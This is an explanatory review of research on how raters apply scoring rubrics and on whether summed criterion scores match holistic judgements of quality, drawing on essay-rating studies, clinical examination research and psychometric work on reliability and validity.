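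## What do raters do when they apply a rubric?

Raters usually form an overall impression as they first read a text. They then work through the rubric, sometimes changing their minds and sometimes looking for wording that fits a score they already favour. This could help explain the halo effect and why criterion scores often add little to the total. Scores don't show how a rater reached them, so researchers have asked raters to describe their thinking and have tracked their eye movements as they work.

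### Asking raters to think aloud

In a think-aloud study, raters say what they are thinking as they read and score. Researchers transcribe the recordings, split the transcripts into short units and give each unit a code, such as "rereads a sentence" or "comments on spelling". The codes show which features raters mention and in what order. A second person can code a sample to check that the codes are clear.

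Cumming, Kantor and Powers (2002) studied people who rated TOEFL essays and distinguished the strategies raters use to understand an essay from those they use to judge it. Other researchers have borrowed their coding scheme. Lumley (2002), in *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test*, says that studies like theirs were starting to produce consistent findings about which features raters mention, but had not shown how raters apply a scale they are given.

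Khaled Barkaoui tested the think-aloud method itself in a 2011 study. Twenty-five raters scored 12 essays silently and then another 12 while thinking aloud, using both a holistic and an analytic scale. Nine said they could not put all their thoughts into words. Six of the nine were experienced raters, who may make some decisions too quickly to report.

Thinking aloud also seems to change the scores. Nineteen raters said it had not affected theirs, but a statistical check found 10 significant shifts in severity out of a possible 50, when chance alone would produce two or three. Some of these shifts may have another cause, because the raters always scored silently first and scored different essays aloud. Five raters said thinking aloud led them to explain and justify their scores more. Think-aloud studies may therefore exaggerate how much raters use rubrics for justification.

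### Differences between raters

Raters who use the same scale can judge essays in quite different ways. In a 1991 study of holistic scoring, Vaughan concluded that raters fall back on their own styles of judging when an essay doesn't fit the criteria, rather than applying a fixed grid to every essay as a computer would.

According to Singer and LeMahieu's *The Effect of Scoring Order on the Independence of Holistic and Analytic Scores* (2011), Wolfe found in 1997 that raters who agreed well with others read faster and more narrowly, and talked almost entirely about features in the rubric. This doesn't show that telling other raters to read narrowly would make them agree more. In *Uncovering Rater's Cognitive Processing and Focus Using Think-Aloud Protocols*, Wolfe leaves the question of how such differences between raters arise to future research.

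Professional background may be one cause. *Assessment of L2 student writing* (2018) tracked the eyes of ten teachers as they evaluated a text by a university student writing in a second language. Compared with the five who taught composition, the five who taught second-language writing tended to spend more time on the text's rhetoric, vocabulary and grammar, and to reread those parts. This result is preliminary because the study used only ten teachers and one text.

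Experience also affects how raters score. Davis (2014) cites research showing that essay raters tend to become more consistent in their own scoring as they gain experience, but not necessarily more consistent with one another. Barkaoui found that novices scored more leniently and less consistently than experienced raters.

Studies disagree on how much the type of scale changes the way raters work. In *Rating scale impact on EFL essay marking*, the four Tunisian teachers also thought aloud while marking some of the essays. They worked in much the same way with both scales, and their approach differed more between teachers than between scales. According to *The Effects of Primacy on Rater Cognition* (Ballard, 2017), a 2010 study by Barkaoui found a larger difference between scales. Raters with a holistic scale focused most on organisation and on how well the essay communicated overall, while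 an analytic scale drew their attention to the separate criteria.

### Fitting an impression to the wording

The idea that rubrics serve to justify scores comes largely from Lumley's study. Four experienced raters thought aloud while scoring 24 texts from an English test that the Australian government used in immigration decisions. They gave each text four scores from 0 to 5, one each for fulfilling the task, conventions of presentation (such as spelling and layout), cohesion and organisation, and grammar. The raters had scored reliably before, and in this study the correlations between pairs of raters ranged from .71 to .91.

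Most of the time, the raters seemed to use the scale as its designers intended. They read the text and commented on whatever stood out, then scored the four criteria one at a time, rereading where necessary and sometimes revising the scores at the end. Lumley classed 89% of the 3,747 comments they made while scoring as related to features in the scale. That figure is slightly high because it includes comments made while only naming a criterion or still reading the text. Without those comments, the share for the task fulfilment criterion falls from 90% to 81%.

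The raters had more trouble with texts that didn't fit the scale. One task asked candidates to describe a house they would like to win in a competition, but some explained why they deserved to win it. The raters' training had covered relevance, and their notes encouraged them to be tolerant. They still reacted very differently to two of these answers:

| Rater | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Irrelevant, scored 1 | Irrelevant, scored 1 |
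| 2 | Irrelevant, scored 2 | Irrelevant but longer, scored 3 |
| 3 | No objection to its relevance | No objection to its relevance |
| 4 | No objection to its relevance | Irrelevant, scored 2 |

Rater 2 said that text B had no confusion of meaning, then gave it a 3, even though the description of that level included some. She seems to have chosen the score by comparing text B with text A.

The clearest example of justification involves a good but very short text. The scale did not mention length. Rater 3 could see that the text matched the description of a 4 for fulfilling the task, but she felt it didn't deserve one, and remarked, "I don't know why I wouldn't give it a four". She first tried marking it down for cohesion, but eventually lowered its score for conventions from 4 to 3, citing a couple of spelling errors.

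Lumley concludes that raters form a complex impression of a text independently of the scale, and that its wording mainly helps them express and defend their scores. But he chose texts whose original scores did not fit the expected pattern, because raters were likely to talk about their difficulties in scoring them. The study is therefore good evidence that experienced raters sometimes choose a score first and then use the scale to justify it, but it can't show how often they do this with ordinary texts.

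In some of the transcripts, however, raters followed the rubric's wording over their own impression. Rater 1 thought that a 1 for text B was rather harsh and that it should probably be a 2, but she gave the 1 because she thought the answer was "entirely inappropriate", as the description of that level put it.

The scale also affected what raters looked for. When they scored cohesion, several commented on missing conjunctions, which the scale did not specifically mention. Rater 3 said that one writer's ideas flowed well but that he should have joined his sentences. Lumley suggests that raters needed something visible to support a separate score for cohesion, and conjunctions are easy to see.

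### What raters look at

Eye tracking shows what raters look at without making them talk. Ballard describes a 2015 study by Winke and Lim, in which nine raters used an analytic rubric to score 40 essays by learners of English. The raters paid most attention to organisation and content, the two columns on the left, and least to mechanics, on the far right, where they also agreed least. Winke and Lim suggested a primacy effect, meaning that people attend more to whatever comes first. But the columns on the right had fewer words and carried fewer points.

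Ballard tested this explanation by reversing the columns. Thirty-one undergraduates with no experience of rating scored the same 20 essays twice, five weeks apart. They used the usual order in one round and the reverse order in the other, and all five criteria carried the same number of points. Some students started with each version. These are the average times they spent looking at each column, based on the 26 students in the eye-tracking results and giving equal weight to the two groups:

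| Criterion | Usual order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 7.3 seconds (first) | 6.6 seconds (last) |
| Organisation | 7.3 seconds | 7.6 seconds |
| Vocabulary | 5.9 seconds | 6.6 seconds |
| Language use | 6.7 seconds | 8.5 seconds |
| Mechanics | 4.0 seconds (last) | 6.6 seconds (first) |

Students spent about 60% more time on mechanics when it came first, but only about 10% less on content when it came last. They also scored mechanics without looking at its column for nearly three of the 20 essays when it came last, compared with just over one when it came first.

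The students may have looked at the mechanics column less because they already knew it, not because they took less care over it, since they remembered it better than the other columns. They also had their own views about what mattered, and after training both groups rated organisation as the most important criterion, whichever version of the rubric they had used.

The effect on scores is much less clear. Ballard reports that a criterion's position affected how severely students scored it, but students using the two versions did not differ significantly in severity on any criterion in either round. Ballard also compared students who had used the same version in different rounds. Across all 20 comparisons, only one was significant at the 5% level, which is what chance alone would produce. When both rounds were combined, students using the usual order scored more harshly, but by about the same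 amount on every criterion. An effect of position should have affected scores on the first and last criteria differently.

Reversing the columns therefore changed where students looked but had little detectable effect on their scores. This fits Kim's finding that the order of the criteria made little difference to halo. In a summary of the project, Ballard recommends putting criteria that raters tend to neglect on the left, or showing criteria one at a time in random order. Both would be easy to try, but there is little evidence yet that either would improve scores.

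Eye movements can't show what a rater thinks of the words on the page, but researchers can combine them with raters' own accounts. In *Raters' scoring process in assessment of interpreting*, Han, Zheng and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 35 raters as they used an analytic rubric, and the raters described their thinking afterwards.

### Should the holistic score come first?

Some testing programmes want a holistic score and criterion scores from the same rater. The usual advice is to give the holistic score first, so that the criteria don't influence it. Singer and LeMahieu tested this advice on 257 papers by American pupils in grades 6 to 8. Twenty-eight raters gave the holistic score first and six gave the criterion scores first. Another five gave only a holistic score, and eight gave only criterion scores. These are some of the average scores on the six-point scale:

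| Score | Holistic first | Criteria first | Only one kind of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic | 2.77 | 3.00 | 2.79 |
| Ideas | 2.89 | 3.22 | 2.88 |
| Organisation | 2.70 | 2.99 | 2.61 |
| Conventions | 2.90 | 2.93 | 2.90 |

When raters gave the holistic score before the criterion scores, it was almost the same on average as the score from raters who gave no criterion scores, but it was significantly higher when they gave it after the criterion scores. Singer and LeMahieu therefore recommend giving it first. They suggest that teachers look for evidence that a paper has reached a certain level, and that scoring six criteria gives them more chances to find it. Similarly, 11 of the 29 chemistry instructors studied by Herridge, Tashiro and Talanquer (2021) said they tried to find something to give points for.

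A simpler explanation is that the six raters who scored the criteria first happened to be lenient. They gave higher scores for ideas and organisation than the raters who gave only criterion scores. Both groups began with the criteria, so the order of scoring can't explain the difference unless knowing that a holistic score would follow made the six raters more generous. The significance test treated the papers as the sample, so it can't show whether another six raters would have scored the same way. Counting errors leaves less room for leniency, which may be why the scores for conventions hardly differed.

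Comparing each group's holistic scores with its own criterion scores removes most of the effect of leniency. By this measure, the order of scoring made almost no difference. The average holistic score was 0.11 below the average of the six criteria when raters scored the criteria first, and 0.09 below it when they gave the holistic score first.

Averages also can't show whether a rater's first score for a paper influenced the next one. Raters' comments suggest that this can happen whether the holistic score or the criterion scores come first. One rater who gave the holistic score first expected her criterion scores to be consistent with it, and had to remind herself that they didn't have to match. Another discussed the criteria for two pages of transcript, then covered the holistic score in one sentence.

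Giving the holistic score first is still reasonable when that score matters most, because it takes no extra work. But the rater's overall verdict can still influence the criterion scores. A programme that needs the two kinds of score to be independent should have different people give them.

### Does the rubric only justify the score?

If raters used a rubric only to justify scores they had already chosen, changing the rubric would change their reasons but not their scores.

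Some evidence suggests that raters need a rubric less than its designers assume. Davis found that the severity and consistency of raters of a speaking test met the standard for operational scoring before they had seen its rubric. Training then improved their agreement, although practice and discussion may have contributed as much as the rubric.

Herridge and colleagues gave the chemistry instructors no rubric, and in 41% of cases the instructors awarded points without writing their own. Several could not justify the points when asked. One said that giving an answer two points had felt a bit arbitrary, and wondered whether the real reason was being a generous grader. These instructors worked alone, though, and raters who have trained together on a shared rubric may have better reasons for their scores.

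The best evidence against the strong version of the claim comes from raters' scores rather than from what they say. In Bouwer and colleagues' study, which used random assignment, undergraduates differed much less in severity when they used a checklist than when they gave an overall score, so the checklist probably did more than give them a new way to defend the same judgements. Lai and colleagues' results are also evidence against the claim, because raters who scored only one criterion agreed more about it than raters who scored all four.

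The claim is more convincing when a rubric leaves room for choice. For example, a rater can easily use an overall impression to decide whether a letter's organisation is "mainly effective". Raters are also more likely to work backwards when a text has a strength or weakness that the rubric leaves out, like the short text that Rater 3 marked down for spelling.

Comments attached to a criterion score are therefore weak evidence of how the rater reached it. If a pupil gets a 3 for conventions and a note about spelling, the spelling errors may have lowered the score, or the rater may have wanted a lower score and then looked for errors. The note can still help the pupil if the words really are misspelled.

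## Does the sum of the criteria match the quality of the whole?

A sum of criterion scores usually ranks work in roughly the same order as a good overall judgement, but it can be badly wrong about a particular piece. The total may be high despite a fatal flaw, or middling because the rubric left out what makes the work excellent. But when people combine many pieces of information in their heads, they often do worse than simple addition.

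In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, the Australian education researcher Royce Sadler (2009) argues against grading by adding up criteria. He argues that analytic and holistic grading would give many works different grades even if raters never made mistakes, and he thinks properly done holistic grading would come closer to the truth. His argument covers open-ended university work such as essays and designs, but not work for which a few measurable criteria define quality completely, such as a method that only has to be correct, efficient and robust.

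Sadler starts from problems that university teachers recognised in their own marking. A work can seem brilliant without being outstanding on every criterion, or do well on every criterion and still seem mediocre. Teachers often respond by adjusting the criterion scores until the total agrees with their overall view. These observations come from conversations, and Sadler doesn't estimate how often the problems occur. He argues that they occur because rubrics leave things out, criteria overlap and interact, and adding the scores is the wrong way to combine them.

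### Can a rubric list everything that matters?

Rubrics for written work commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler collected more than 50 from published lists. Some qualities may be impossible to put into words, even for experts who recognise them. If an unlisted quality is crucial to one essay, the teacher has to either ignore it or break the promise that only the listed criteria count.

The best reply to Sadler's argument is that a short list of criteria can still produce nearly the right total, because the qualities of good writing tend to occur together. If 50 criteria mattered equally and any two of them correlated at .5, the sum of any ten would correlate at .96 with the sum of all 50. The shorter list would still misjudge about 6% of works by more than half a standard deviation, however, and Sadler's argument holds if even some works are misjudged in this way.

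A rubric can also reserve a few points for strengths that nobody foresaw. Qualities that nobody can describe are harder to account for. A rater may be right that an essay has something special but cannot easily show that this is more than personal taste. Sample texts may help, since people can learn to recognise a quality from examples without a definition.

### Do overlapping criteria spoil the total?

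Teachers may find "coherence" and "structure" hard to separate when scoring. Sadler says that teachers who work down a list of criteria often find that the earlier ones have already covered everything the later ones were supposed to measure. Adding the scores then counts the same quality more than once.

Double counting does little harm to a ranking, and the more two criteria overlap, the less it matters which one counts double. Robyn Dawes gives an example in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). If two qualities X and Y are unrelated, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at .80. If the qualities correlate at .8, the totals correlate at .98.

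Sadler accepts that a scheme can produce a grade even if its criteria overlap. Overlap is a more serious problem for feedback, because a student who gets a 2 for coherence and a 4 for structure may not know what to change.

### Can a sum handle interactions?

When scores are summed, a given score on one criterion adds the same amount to the total regardless of the scores on the others. Sadler objects that qualities can work together or undermine one another. Six criteria form 15 pairs and 42 larger combinations, and any of these could affect the quality of the whole. For example, a confident tone improves correct medical advice but makes wrong advice more dangerous.

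A sum can be a good approximation even when the qualities interact. Dawes describes a 1961 experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which people learned to estimate the value of ellipses that varied in size, eccentricity and greyness. The true value was *ij* + *jk* + *ik*, where *i*, *j* and *k* are the three features, so no feature was worth anything without another. The sum of the three features still correlated at .97 with the true value. The participants' estimates correlated at only .84, although they were shown the right answer after every trial.

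Adding the features worked because increasing any one of them never made an ellipse less valuable. Dawes calls this relationship conditionally monotone, meaning that a higher score on one variable goes with a better outcome, whatever the scores on the others. Confidence in medical advice doesn't meet this condition, but a rubric could replace it with "expresses as much confidence as the evidence supports", which does. But someone has to notice the problem first, and rubric writers can't anticipate every interaction.

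### When one failure should outweigh everything else

Suppose someone describes symptoms of a heart attack and asks for advice. A rubric for the answer has ten equally weighted criteria, including explaining the possible causes, using plain language, and telling the person to get emergency help. An answer that meets every criterion except the one about emergency help scores 0.9, because compensatory aggregation lets the other nine make up for the omission.

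Under conjunctive aggregation, an answer gets credit only if it meets every criterion in a group. The group could be all ten criteria or just the emergency referral. These are the scores that different answers would get:

| Answer | Equal weights | Referral counts nine times | All ten required | Referral required, then equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except the referral | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
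| The referral and seven others | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Only the referral | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Everything, but the rater misses a minor point | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Everything, but the rater misses the referral | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Giving the referral a large weight helps, but an answer that omits it can still earn half the credit. Requiring all ten criteria prevents this, but it gives a nearly perfect answer the same zero as a useless one, so the score doesn't reflect improvement until an answer meets every criterion. The rule also penalizes a lapse in plain language as heavily as a missing referral.

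Requiring all ten criteria also makes scoring errors more damaging. If a rater judges each criterion correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a perfect answer has a 60% chance of getting any credit (.95¹⁰). With equal weights, the same errors would lower its score by 0.05 on average. Requiring only the referral reduces the chance of wrongly losing all credit to 5%, but an answer without the referral also has a 5% chance of passing. Taking the majority of three independent verdicts on that criterion would cut both risks to about 0.7%.

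It therefore makes sense to require only the few criteria whose failure would make the rest worthless, and to check those carefully. Medical schools often set a similar requirement in clinical examinations, where candidates must reach an overall pass mark and pass a minimum number of stations. The choice of rule has other effects when a model trains on the score, which a later section explains.

Sadler gives the example of a student who barely addresses the assigned question. Good presentation can't make up for that, and he thinks giving credit for the presentation misleads the student. He also describes a disjunctive rule, under which a high standard on one criterion is enough for a particular grade. Experienced assessors may use different rules at different grade levels without realising it, which would help explain why their overall judgements differ from weighted sums.

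### Evidence from clinical examinations

Medical educators have compared sums of narrow criteria with expert judgement in objective structured clinical examinations (OSCEs), where candidates do a different clinical task at each station. Examiners can tick off actions on a checklist, use a global rating scale, or do both. Researchers can then compare the scores with an independent measure, such as each candidate's years of training.

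Regehr and colleagues (1998) tested 53 surgery residents, with one to six years of postgraduate training, on eight simulated procedures. For each procedure, one surgeon filled in a checklist and then a global scale, while another used only the global scale. Checklist scores accounted for 58% of the variance in level of training. Adding the same surgeon's global ratings raised this to 71%. The global ratings were also more consistent across procedures (.89 and .85, compared with .79 for the checklist), and filling in a checklist first did not make them more reliable or valid.

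If the surgeons knew which residents were senior, this could have influenced their global ratings more than their checklists. But the pattern was very similar when the researchers used the scores to predict independent evaluations of the finished operations. This is good evidence that the surgeons noticed something about technical skill that the checklists missed.

Hodges, Regehr and colleagues made a stronger claim in the title of a 1999 paper, *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*. One plausible reason is that an experienced psychiatrist may recognise a disorder after a few well-chosen questions, while a student who works through every standard question ticks more boxes.

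The claim became widely accepted, but Wood and Pugh (2019) point out that it rested mainly on this one study, which used just two psychiatry stations. They analysed 27 stations taken by internal medicine residents in their first four years after graduation. Checklist and rating-scale scores rose equally with training at 13 stations, and rating-scale scores alone rose at only one. This makes it unlikely that checklists generally miss growing expertise among trainees, but it's weaker evidence about doctors with decades of experience, who may use more shortcuts.

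The format of the checklist may matter too. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* tested 45 physicians on heart ultrasound and found that both a checklist and a global scale distinguished levels of expertise. The checklist used five-point scales instead of the usual yes/no items, so an examiner could give more credit for doing something well than for merely doing it.

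In the review of 45 simulation studies that found almost no difference in inter-rater reliability between checklists and global scales, checklist and global scores correlated at .76, according to Sherbino's summary in *#KeyLIMEPodcast 86*. Given how reliable each score was, a checklist score and a global score from independent raters could correlate at no more than about .80. The two methods therefore seem to rank people similarly, although the same rater may sometimes have given both scores, which would raise the correlation. Global scores were more consistent across stations (.80, against .69 for checklists).

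Some later evidence supports Regehr and colleagues. Dankbaar and colleagues examined 144 trainee family doctors in emergency care and found that checklist scores correlated at only .19 with overall ratings. The overall ratings correlated at .27 with a knowledge test and the checklist scores at .14, but this difference could be due to chance, and many trainees had nearly full marks on some of the checklists.

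"Global" is a misleading name for some of these scales. The review reports that items within the same global scale were highly consistent (.92), so those scales had several items. An examiner who scores several broad qualities and adds up the scores is using something close to an analytic rating scale. The clinical studies therefore support preferring broad, graded criteria to narrow yes/no items more strongly than they support preferring a single overall judgement to a sum of scores.

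### The case for adding up the parts

Psychologists have compared expert judgement with formulas since at least the 1950s, mostly for making predictions. Dawes reviews studies in which people and formulas used the same information to predict outcomes such as students' grades. He calls a formula "proper" if its weights come from data on past outcomes, and "improper" if they are chosen in some other way, such as counting every variable equally after putting them on a common scale.

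Even improper formulas did well. At the University of Oregon, an admissions committee's ratings of psychology graduate students correlated at .19 with the faculty's later ratings of them. An equally weighted sum of test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's previous university correlated at .48 with those later ratings. The committee's figure is uncertain because it comes from only 23 of the 111 students, but equal weights beat the average judge in all five studies that Dawes tabulates. Random weights did at least as well as the average judge in all five, as long as each variable counted in the right direction.

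Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. In a 1972 study by Einhorn, expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then rated the overall severity of each case. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a formula based on the features they had coded did.

Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, combined 25 samples from 17 studies of job applicants and students. These are the average correlations between predictions and outcomes:

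| Outcome | Formula | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Career advancement | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in job training | .31 | .16 |
| Student grades | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic results | .47 | .46 |

The experts did worse than the formulas even though they often had more information. One reason is that judges weigh the same information differently from one candidate to the next, which usually adds more error than insight. A formula that applies a judge's average weights tends to predict better than the judge. But the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes when Kuncel and colleagues made the strictest allowance for how much worse a fitted formula does on new people.

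People's ratings can also become more consistent when they judge one quality at a time. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006) explain in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations* that the US National Institutes of Health had refused to switch to separate ratings for research proposals because nobody had tested them on scientific material. In their own test, raters of conference talks agreed more in four of six sessions when they scored five criteria than when they gave one overall score.

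Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, asked people to evaluate colleges and job applicants. Totals of the ratings for separate characteristics related more closely to those characteristics than overall ratings did, which is unsurprising because the totals included nothing else. People's choices between pairs of colleges provided a better test. The totals matched these choices better than overall ratings did with 10 colleges, but not with 60. Participants still preferred giving overall ratings.

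### Predicting an outcome and defining quality

Sadler knew about the research on formulas and gave three reasons why it doesn't apply to grading, but two of them are not very convincing. He says that rubric criteria are not measured variables, but neither were the features that Einhorn's doctors coded by eye. He also says that teachers choose their criteria and weights without an accepted rule, but Dawes found that arbitrary weights often work well.

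Sadler's other reason, that grading has no outcome to check the formula against, is much better. An admissions committee can wait and see who gets good grades, but no later event reveals the true quality of an essay. If quality is what competent readers would conclude after careful thought, then a total that contradicts their conclusion is wrong, even if similar totals predict exam results well. Sadler and Dawes can therefore both be right, because a sum can be the best available way to predict an outcome without being a correct definition of quality.

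The same letter can raise both kinds of question. A town council might want to know which version of the library letter would persuade the most residents. It could survey residents and see whether a formula or an expert predicted the results better. A teacher might want to know which version is better written, which a survey can't settle.

Dawes thought that sums could be useful even when nobody can measure the outcome, as long as people know which qualities are desirable. One of his examples is the Denver police department's choice of a new bullet. Officials could not agree on how to weigh stopping power, injury and danger to bystanders, so two researchers had ballistics experts rate bullets on each and then weighted the three equally. Here the sum expressed a decision about what mattered. But the chosen bullet was better than the old one on all three, so any sensible rule would have ranked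 it above the old one. The example supports judging the qualities separately more than it supports adding them.

Even where an outcome exists, a good correlation can hide rare but disastrous mistakes. Remus and Jenicke criticised the use of correlations in this research because some mistakes are more serious than others. Dawes replied that most social decisions involve choosing the best of several options, which requires only a good ranking. This answers the objection for graduate admissions, but not for medical advice. If only a few answers in a thousand leave out an essential referral, a sum that scores those answers at 0.9 could still correlate very well with expert opinion.

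Sadler's argument doesn't justify trusting any one reader's overall impression either, because his claim is about holistic judgement done properly. He concedes that holistic marking suffers from fatigue, shifting standards, bias, and contrast with the previous piece of work, and that neither method has a sound theory behind it. A tired teacher's single mark is only an estimate of what a careful panel would decide, and a sum of criteria might well be a closer estimate. Researchers could test this by comparing both with the panel's verdict, although Sadler would object that the verdict is itself subjective.

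He also suggests testing a rubric by looking for outstanding works that don't excel on all the criteria, and for works that do well on all of them but are not good. A teacher who finds either should consider a new criterion or a different rule for combining scores. Examination boards can look for such cases routinely if they collect both kinds of score. Pell, Homer and Fuller (2015), in *Investigating disparity between global grades and checklist scores in OSCEs*, developed measures of the gap between global grades and checklist scores at each station to help identify faulty stations. The gap alone can't show which score is wrong. Examiners may have liked a confident candidate who skipped an important step, or the checklist may have left out something that good doctors do.

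## Can a more reliable score be a less valid one?

A more reliable score can be less valid if it became more reliable because raters started judging something easier to agree on. Two raters will agree more readily about how many words are misspelled in the library letter than about whether it would persuade a council. A school that cares about persuasion could improve agreement by scoring spelling instead, but the score would be a worse measure of persuasion. Reliability still matters, because random error limits how closely any score can follow the construct it is meant to measure.

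### Two ways to raise reliability

The correlation between a score and its construct depends on how reliable the score is and on how close it is to the right target:

correlation = √reliability × true correlation.

The true correlation is what would remain if averaging over unlimited raters removed all the random error. Even if the target is measured without error, the observed correlation can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability. For a typical reader in Diederich's study, with a reliability of .31, the limit is .56.

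Suppose one rubric for the library letter covers persuasiveness. Its scores have a reliability of .60 and a true correlation of .95 with persuasive writing. Another rubric mostly covers spelling and layout, with a reliability of .90 and a true correlation of .70. Then

persuasiveness: √.60 × .95 = .74

spelling and layout: √.90 × .70 = .66.

The second rubric is much more reliable but less valid. A gain in reliability this large can offset some loss of accuracy in the target, but to offset the loss here, the true correlation would have to stay above about .78.

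The school could instead keep the first rubric and add a rater. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of two raters' scores has a reliability of .75, which raises its correlation with persuasive writing to .82. More raters would bring that correlation closer to .95, while the spelling rubric's correlation could never exceed .70. Averaging scores from more independent raters makes the result more valid as well as more reliable, but changing what the raters judge can make it less valid.

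### The attenuation paradox

A test can also lose validity as it becomes more reliable even though every question measures the right thing. According to Engelhard (1993), in *What is The Attenuation Paradox?*, the psychologist Jane Loevinger named this the attenuation paradox in 1954, but Gulliksen and Tucker had described it in the 1940s. Gulliksen's method for making a test reliable was to use questions that correlate highly with one another and that about half of the candidates get right. Tucker considered what would happen if the questions were perfectly reliable. Anyone who passed one would pass them all, so the only possible scores would be zero and full marks. The test would sort people into two groups with perfect consistency but would not measure any differences within each group.

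The effect is easy to calculate for a ten-question test of this kind, if ability follows a normal curve:

| Reliability of the total | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|
| .83 | .89 |
| .89 | .90 |
| .96 | .88 |
| 1.00 | .80 |

Linacre (1996), in *True-Score Reliability or Rasch Validity?*, found the same pattern in a simulated 40-question test. Validity rose with reliability over most of the range, then fell when reliability was very high.

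Psychometricians disagreed about how much this mattered. Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, argued that an ordinary correlation was the wrong measure because the relationship between scores and ability is curved. With a better measure, the paradox remained but covered a smaller range, and Lord thought people greatly exaggerated how often it occurred in real tests. Engelhard reports in *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox* that Tucker accepted the paradox but still thought it safer for questions to be too reliable than not reliable enough.

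The paradox is rarely a concern for a single rater's essay scores, which are seldom reliable enough for it to arise. But a rubric can produce a milder version. When scores on the criteria rise and fall together, as they did in the Western Australian writing test, the total looks very consistent but gives little more information than the score on one criterion would.

### Can there be validity without reliability?

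In 1994 the assessment researcher Pamela Moss asked this question in the title of an article. Many American colleges had begun to judge students on portfolios, collections of work that can differ greatly from one student to the next. O'Neill (2024) summarises Moss's argument in *Reframing Reliability for Writing Assessment*. Reliability, if it means measured consistency between independent observations, requires a good deal of standardisation. Some kinds of intellectual work can't be standardised, so a programme that insists on high reliability figures may have to stop assessing them.

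Moss proposed an alternative based on hermeneutics, the study of interpretation. Readers who know the context would interpret a student's work as a whole, debate their interpretations using the evidence, and reach a decision by consensus or compromise. Moss wanted to keep reliability but allow other approaches where they suited the purpose better.

Mislevy (1994), in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?*, replied that the answer depends on what "reliability" means. Validity requires credible evidence for the intended conclusion, but not a high inter-rater correlation, which is only one way of checking that evidence. A conclusion drawn from misleading or unrepresentative work might be right by luck, but it wouldn't be valid. Li (2003), in *The Resolution of Some Paradoxes Related to Reliability and Validity*, also attributed some of the controversy to inconsistent definitions of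 reliability.

Mislevy's distinction resolves the contradiction, but it doesn't explain how to check a committee's decision. After a debate, the members' opinions are no longer independent, so their agreement may only mean that one of them argued confidently. A college could have two committees judge the same portfolios separately. If they often reached different decisions, a student's result would depend on which committee read the work, however thoughtful the discussion was.

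In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick described the trade-off as a choice between depth and breadth, and he thought that people often misdescribed it. In the same testing time, a school can either study one complex performance closely or sample many shorter ones, which better predict how the student would do on other tasks.

Messick was also wary of assuming that realistic tasks are valid. In *The Interplay of Evidence and Consequences in the Validation of Performance Assessments* (1992; journal version 1994), he treated "authentic" and "direct" as claims that need evidence. "Authentic" implies that the assessment leaves out nothing important, and "direct" implies that nothing irrelevant affects the score. A portfolio of real writing could meet neither claim, for example if it contained no persuasive writing and readers rewarded attractive presentation.

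### What disagreement can reveal

Some writing researchers object to treating all disagreement between readers as error. Brian Huot argued that the field overvalues inter-rater reliability, and Bob Broad challenged the use of standardised holistic scoring for portfolios. In their view, two experienced readers may disagree because each has noticed something real, and training them to give the same score can hide what they noticed. Averaging their scores also hides the disagreement. If four readers give one letter 3, 3, 3 and 3 and another 1, 1, 5 and 5, both letters average 3, but the writer of the second would probably want to know that its readers were divided.

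Scoring can draw on readers' expertise without becoming less reliable. O'Neill describes a system in which college teachers decided whether a new student belonged in the writing course they had most recently taught. Its developer, Smith, found that these placement decisions were more reliable than conventional holistic scoring. The teachers knew their courses well, which may have made it easier to judge consistently who belonged in them than to rate writing on a general scale of quality.

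But disagreement can also be noise. Having readers score the same work again after they have forgotten it can help tell the difference. A reader who gives the letter a 1 both times has a stable objection, while one who gives it a 1 and then a 4 may have been tired. Even a stable objection could be a prejudice, so readers should also explain their objections.

A student whose work gets only one reading can't benefit from what a second reader would have noticed. A school that wants to learn from disagreement between readers has to pay for several of them, and the average of their scores will be more reliable anyway.

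### Agreement about surface features

Readers may also agree because they all react to the same superficial feature. *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing* (Rezaei and Lovorn, 2010) cites Davida Charney's 1984 overview of holistic scoring for the point that obvious but superficial features strongly influence even trained readers. It also describes a 1966 study by Scannell and Marshall, in which graders told to mark only the content still often gave lower scores to essays with errors in spelling, grammar and punctuation.

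Length is harder to interpret. On the TOEFL history essays that Lee and colleagues studied, word count predicted the development scores about as well as another two raters would have. But longer essays usually contain more developed arguments, so the raters weren't necessarily rewarding length for its own sake.

Experiments can separate features that normally occur together. Rezaei and Lovorn wrote two answers to a question about economic globalisation. One was polished but did not properly answer the question and cited no sources. The other answered every part of the question and cited suitable sources, but had 20 deliberate errors in spelling, grammar and sentence structure. Over 300 students of education or business each graded one of the answers out of 100, first without a rubric and then with one. Many of the education students were already teachers. The rubric gave only 10 points for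 mechanics.

These are the average grades, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Graders | Essay | Without rubric | With rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education students | Polished, poor answer | 79.6 (10.5) | 68.0 (15.1) |
| Education students | Good answer, 20 errors | 72.8 (10.0) | 58.5 (15.0) |
| Business students | Polished, poor answer | 67.8 (10.2) | 58.4 (14.3) |
| Business students | Good answer, 20 errors | 73.1 (12.6) | 59.2 (14.9) |

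Rezaei and Lovorn conclude that the rubric did not improve reliability, because grades for the same essay varied more with it. This is weak evidence, since the graders always used the rubric second and the rubric may have encouraged them to use more of the scale. With only one essay per grader, the study also can't show how large the errors are compared with the real differences between essays.

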